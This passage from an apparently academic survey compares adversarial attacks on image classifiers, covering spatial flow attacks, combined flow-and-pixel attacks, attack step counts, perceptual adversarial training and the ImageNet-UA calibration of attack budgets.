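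Jordan and colleagues kept the roughness penalty alongside the hard bound. The penalty makes the flows look better but weakens the search by discouraging flows that the bound allows. An evaluator who wants the worst case over all flows of up to 1.6 pixels should drop the penalty, while one who wants only smooth flows needs a hard limit on roughness.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, get such a limit without a penalty. Their Elastic attack optimizes a rough field $W$, clips each entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and uses a smoothed copy of $W$ as the flow. The smoothing takes weighted averages, so the flow can't exceed $\varepsilon$ either. With their Gaussian filter, which has a standard deviation of about three pixels, each coordinate of the flow can differ between adjacent pixels by at most

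$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{3\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.27\,\varepsilon .$$

Size and smoothness are then both hard constraints, and projection still only requires clipping. The threat set is smaller, though, because Elastic can't produce the sharp local kinks that StAdv can.

Later flow attacks changed the optimizer again. *SSTA* (2023) restricts the flow to the salient part of the image and uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. *STBA* (2024) attacks models whose gradients are unavailable, so it estimates the gradient with respect to the flow, and it applies the flow to the image's high-frequency detail. Both also change where the flow acts, so comparing their success rates with StAdv's wouldn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

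### Combined attacks and the number of steps

Jordan and colleagues also combined flows with pixel changes, optimizing both at once. They prove that the combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone, if the original image has both flat areas and sharp edges. For example, suppose the flow limit is 0.4 pixels and the pixel limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Where all neighboring pixels differ by less than 10, a flow changes a pixel by less than $2\times0.4\times10 = 8$. At an edge with a difference of 100, a flow can change a pixel by 40. Changing the flat area by 8 and the edge by 40 therefore requires both attacks.

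A network trained against combined pixel changes and flows had 36.1% accuracy under pixel changes alone, 24.3% under flows alone and 9.7% under both. Most of that drop probably comes from the larger threat set. But adding a flow of 0.4 pixels to the pixel attack lowered accuracy to 22.8% and cut the average LPIPS distance by 7%, so the attack became both stronger and, by that measure, less visible.

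In another experiment, which does isolate the effect of the search, Jordan and colleagues looked for errors at the smallest LPIPS distance, with no limit on pixel changes. Unlimited pixel changes can already produce any image, so adding a flow can't enlarge the set of possible images. Yet the distance was about a third smaller with the flow. The pixel-only search had missed closer errors that it could have reached, and a better way of parameterizing the changes found them.

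Optimizing more parameters also takes more steps. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked CIFAR-10 models with 100 steps, the number they used in training, and with 300. In the table, "L∞" is a pixel attack with a limit of 8/255, and TRADES is another defense designed to resist such attacks.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy, 100 steps | Accuracy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L∞ | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| StAdv | StAdv | 30.5% | 26.2% |
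| ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv | 50.2% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | All three | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| ReColorAdv + L∞ | L∞ | 21.4% | 7.5% |
| ReColorAdv + L∞ | ReColorAdv + L∞ | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| All three | All three | 8.8% | 3.6% |

Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks gain more from extra steps because they have more parameters, but this can't be the full explanation. With extra steps, the plain L∞ attack also removes about two thirds of the accuracy of the model trained on ReColorAdv plus L∞, while it hardly improves against the L∞-trained model. The model trained on the combined attack seems to have learned to resist attacks only up to about the number of steps used in training.

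The combined attacks were still not fully optimized at 300 steps. An attack that combines StAdv with pixel changes can always set the pixel changes to zero, so it should never do worse than StAdv alone. On the model trained on ReColorAdv plus L∞, however, StAdv alone left 4.1% accuracy at 100 steps and 2.7% at 300, while the combination left 7.9% and 4.1%. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the same comparison can test any combined attack with no extra work. Starting the combined search from the best single attack is a simple fix.

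### When perceptual training beat training on the attack itself

Laidlaw and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, perceptual adversarial training defended against StAdv at the standard bound better than training on StAdv at that same bound. The perceptually trained model, which used AlexNet to measure distance, kept 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for the StAdv-trained model. The result was similar for ReColorAdv.

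| Training | Unaltered images | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| StAdv, doubled bound | 83.9% | 76.1% | 13.9% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| ReColorAdv, doubled bound | 92.0% | 0.3% | 81.2% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4% | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% |

Laidlaw and colleagues conjecture that training on a wider range of changes helps robustness carry over to new images, even within one threat set. To test this, they doubled the bounds when training on StAdv and ReColorAdv, and both models then beat perceptual training. Their other experiments also suggest that the range of changes matters. When they lowered the AlexNet bound from 1.0 to 0.7, accuracy under StAdv fell from 64.5% to 33.2%.

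A weak training optimizer would produce much the same results. Laidlaw and colleagues used 10 attack steps in training and 200 in testing. Laidlaw and Feizi had used 100 in training, and Kang and colleagues used 30 for Elastic because they found it harder to optimize than their other attacks. If 10 steps move the flow only about halfway to its bound, and the step size grows with the bound, then doubling the bound lets training cover the flows used in the test. Training on ReColorAdv also lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.4 points, and doubling the bound lowered it by only another 1.4 while adding 16 points of robustness, which suggests that the training attack may have been fairly weak.

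But some evidence goes the other way. On ImageNet-100, also with 10 training steps, the StAdv-trained model kept 65.3% accuracy under StAdv, while the perceptually trained models kept 51.3% and 39.0%. If the steps in the CIFAR-10 experiment had a fixed length too short to reach the original bound, doubling the bound would have changed almost nothing. The missing experiment is to train at the original bound with 100 steps. If accuracy under StAdv rises toward 76%, the optimizer was the problem; if it stays near 54%, the conjecture of Laidlaw and colleagues looks right. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published numbers don't separate them.

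Accuracy under StAdv also varies a lot between papers, even for models with nominally the same training:

| CIFAR-10 training | Jordan and colleagues | Laidlaw and Feizi | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 14.0% | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | – | 26.6% | 9.2% |
| StAdv | 23.9% | 26.2% | 53.9% |

A weaker test can't fully explain the last column, because the same test was harder on the L∞-trained models. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger network and a different training recipe. Whatever the cause, the results for models trained against StAdv differ by 30 points. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, TRADES did as well against StAdv as StAdv training did, without using any flows in training.

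### Choosing budgets for unfamiliar attacks

Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA suite to test models against attacks that weren't used in their training. It contains an L1 attack, a JPEG attack, Elastic, and attacks that add optimized fog, snow or striped noise. A limit of 2 means something different for each attack, so the suite needs a common scale.

Their scale is the accuracy that adversarial training can achieve. For attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$, they train models against $A$ at a range of sizes and record the best accuracy under attack, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$. The smallest candidate size is one that barely hurts such a model. The largest is the point where accuracy drops below 25% or the images confuse people. Between these, they choose six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of an L∞ attack. A model's score is then

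$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

Testing at six sizes reduces the risk that a single budget gives a misleading result. One L2-trained model did well against small Elastic flows but badly against large ones. The suite also shows how narrow L∞ tests are. As the L∞ training limit rose from 4 to 32 (out of 255), the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72 to 88, while the average over the six other attacks fell from 42 to 32.

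The definition also handles the StAdv puzzle, because ATA takes the best result over several training sizes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the reference would be at least the 76.1% reached by training with the doubled bound, not 53.9%. Perceptual training would then score at most 85 at that one attack size, instead of 120.

But ATA depends on the optimizer as well as the threat set. If an attack searches badly, models look robust to it at every size, so the calibration assigns it larger changes to match the L∞ figures. A weak optimizer can also distort UAR. For example, if a stronger attack lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 30% and the reference accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model's UAR falls from 75 to 50.

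Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by testing with 200 steps, compared with 10 in training (30 for Elastic). For Elastic, JPEG and the Lp attacks, they set the step size to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ steps. Ten steps can therefore cover a total distance of about $3\varepsilon$, while 200 steps, each less than a quarter as long, can cover about $14\varepsilon$. The longer attack has room to change direction, but all 200 steps still use the same kind of search.

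Laidlaw and colleagues calibrated by visibility instead, which doesn't depend on how often the attack succeeds. Their ImageNet-100 tests used a "medium" bound for each attack. At that bound, people noticed the changes in 17% of StAdv images but 42% of ReColorAdv images, so accuracies under the two attacks still aren't measured at equal visibility.
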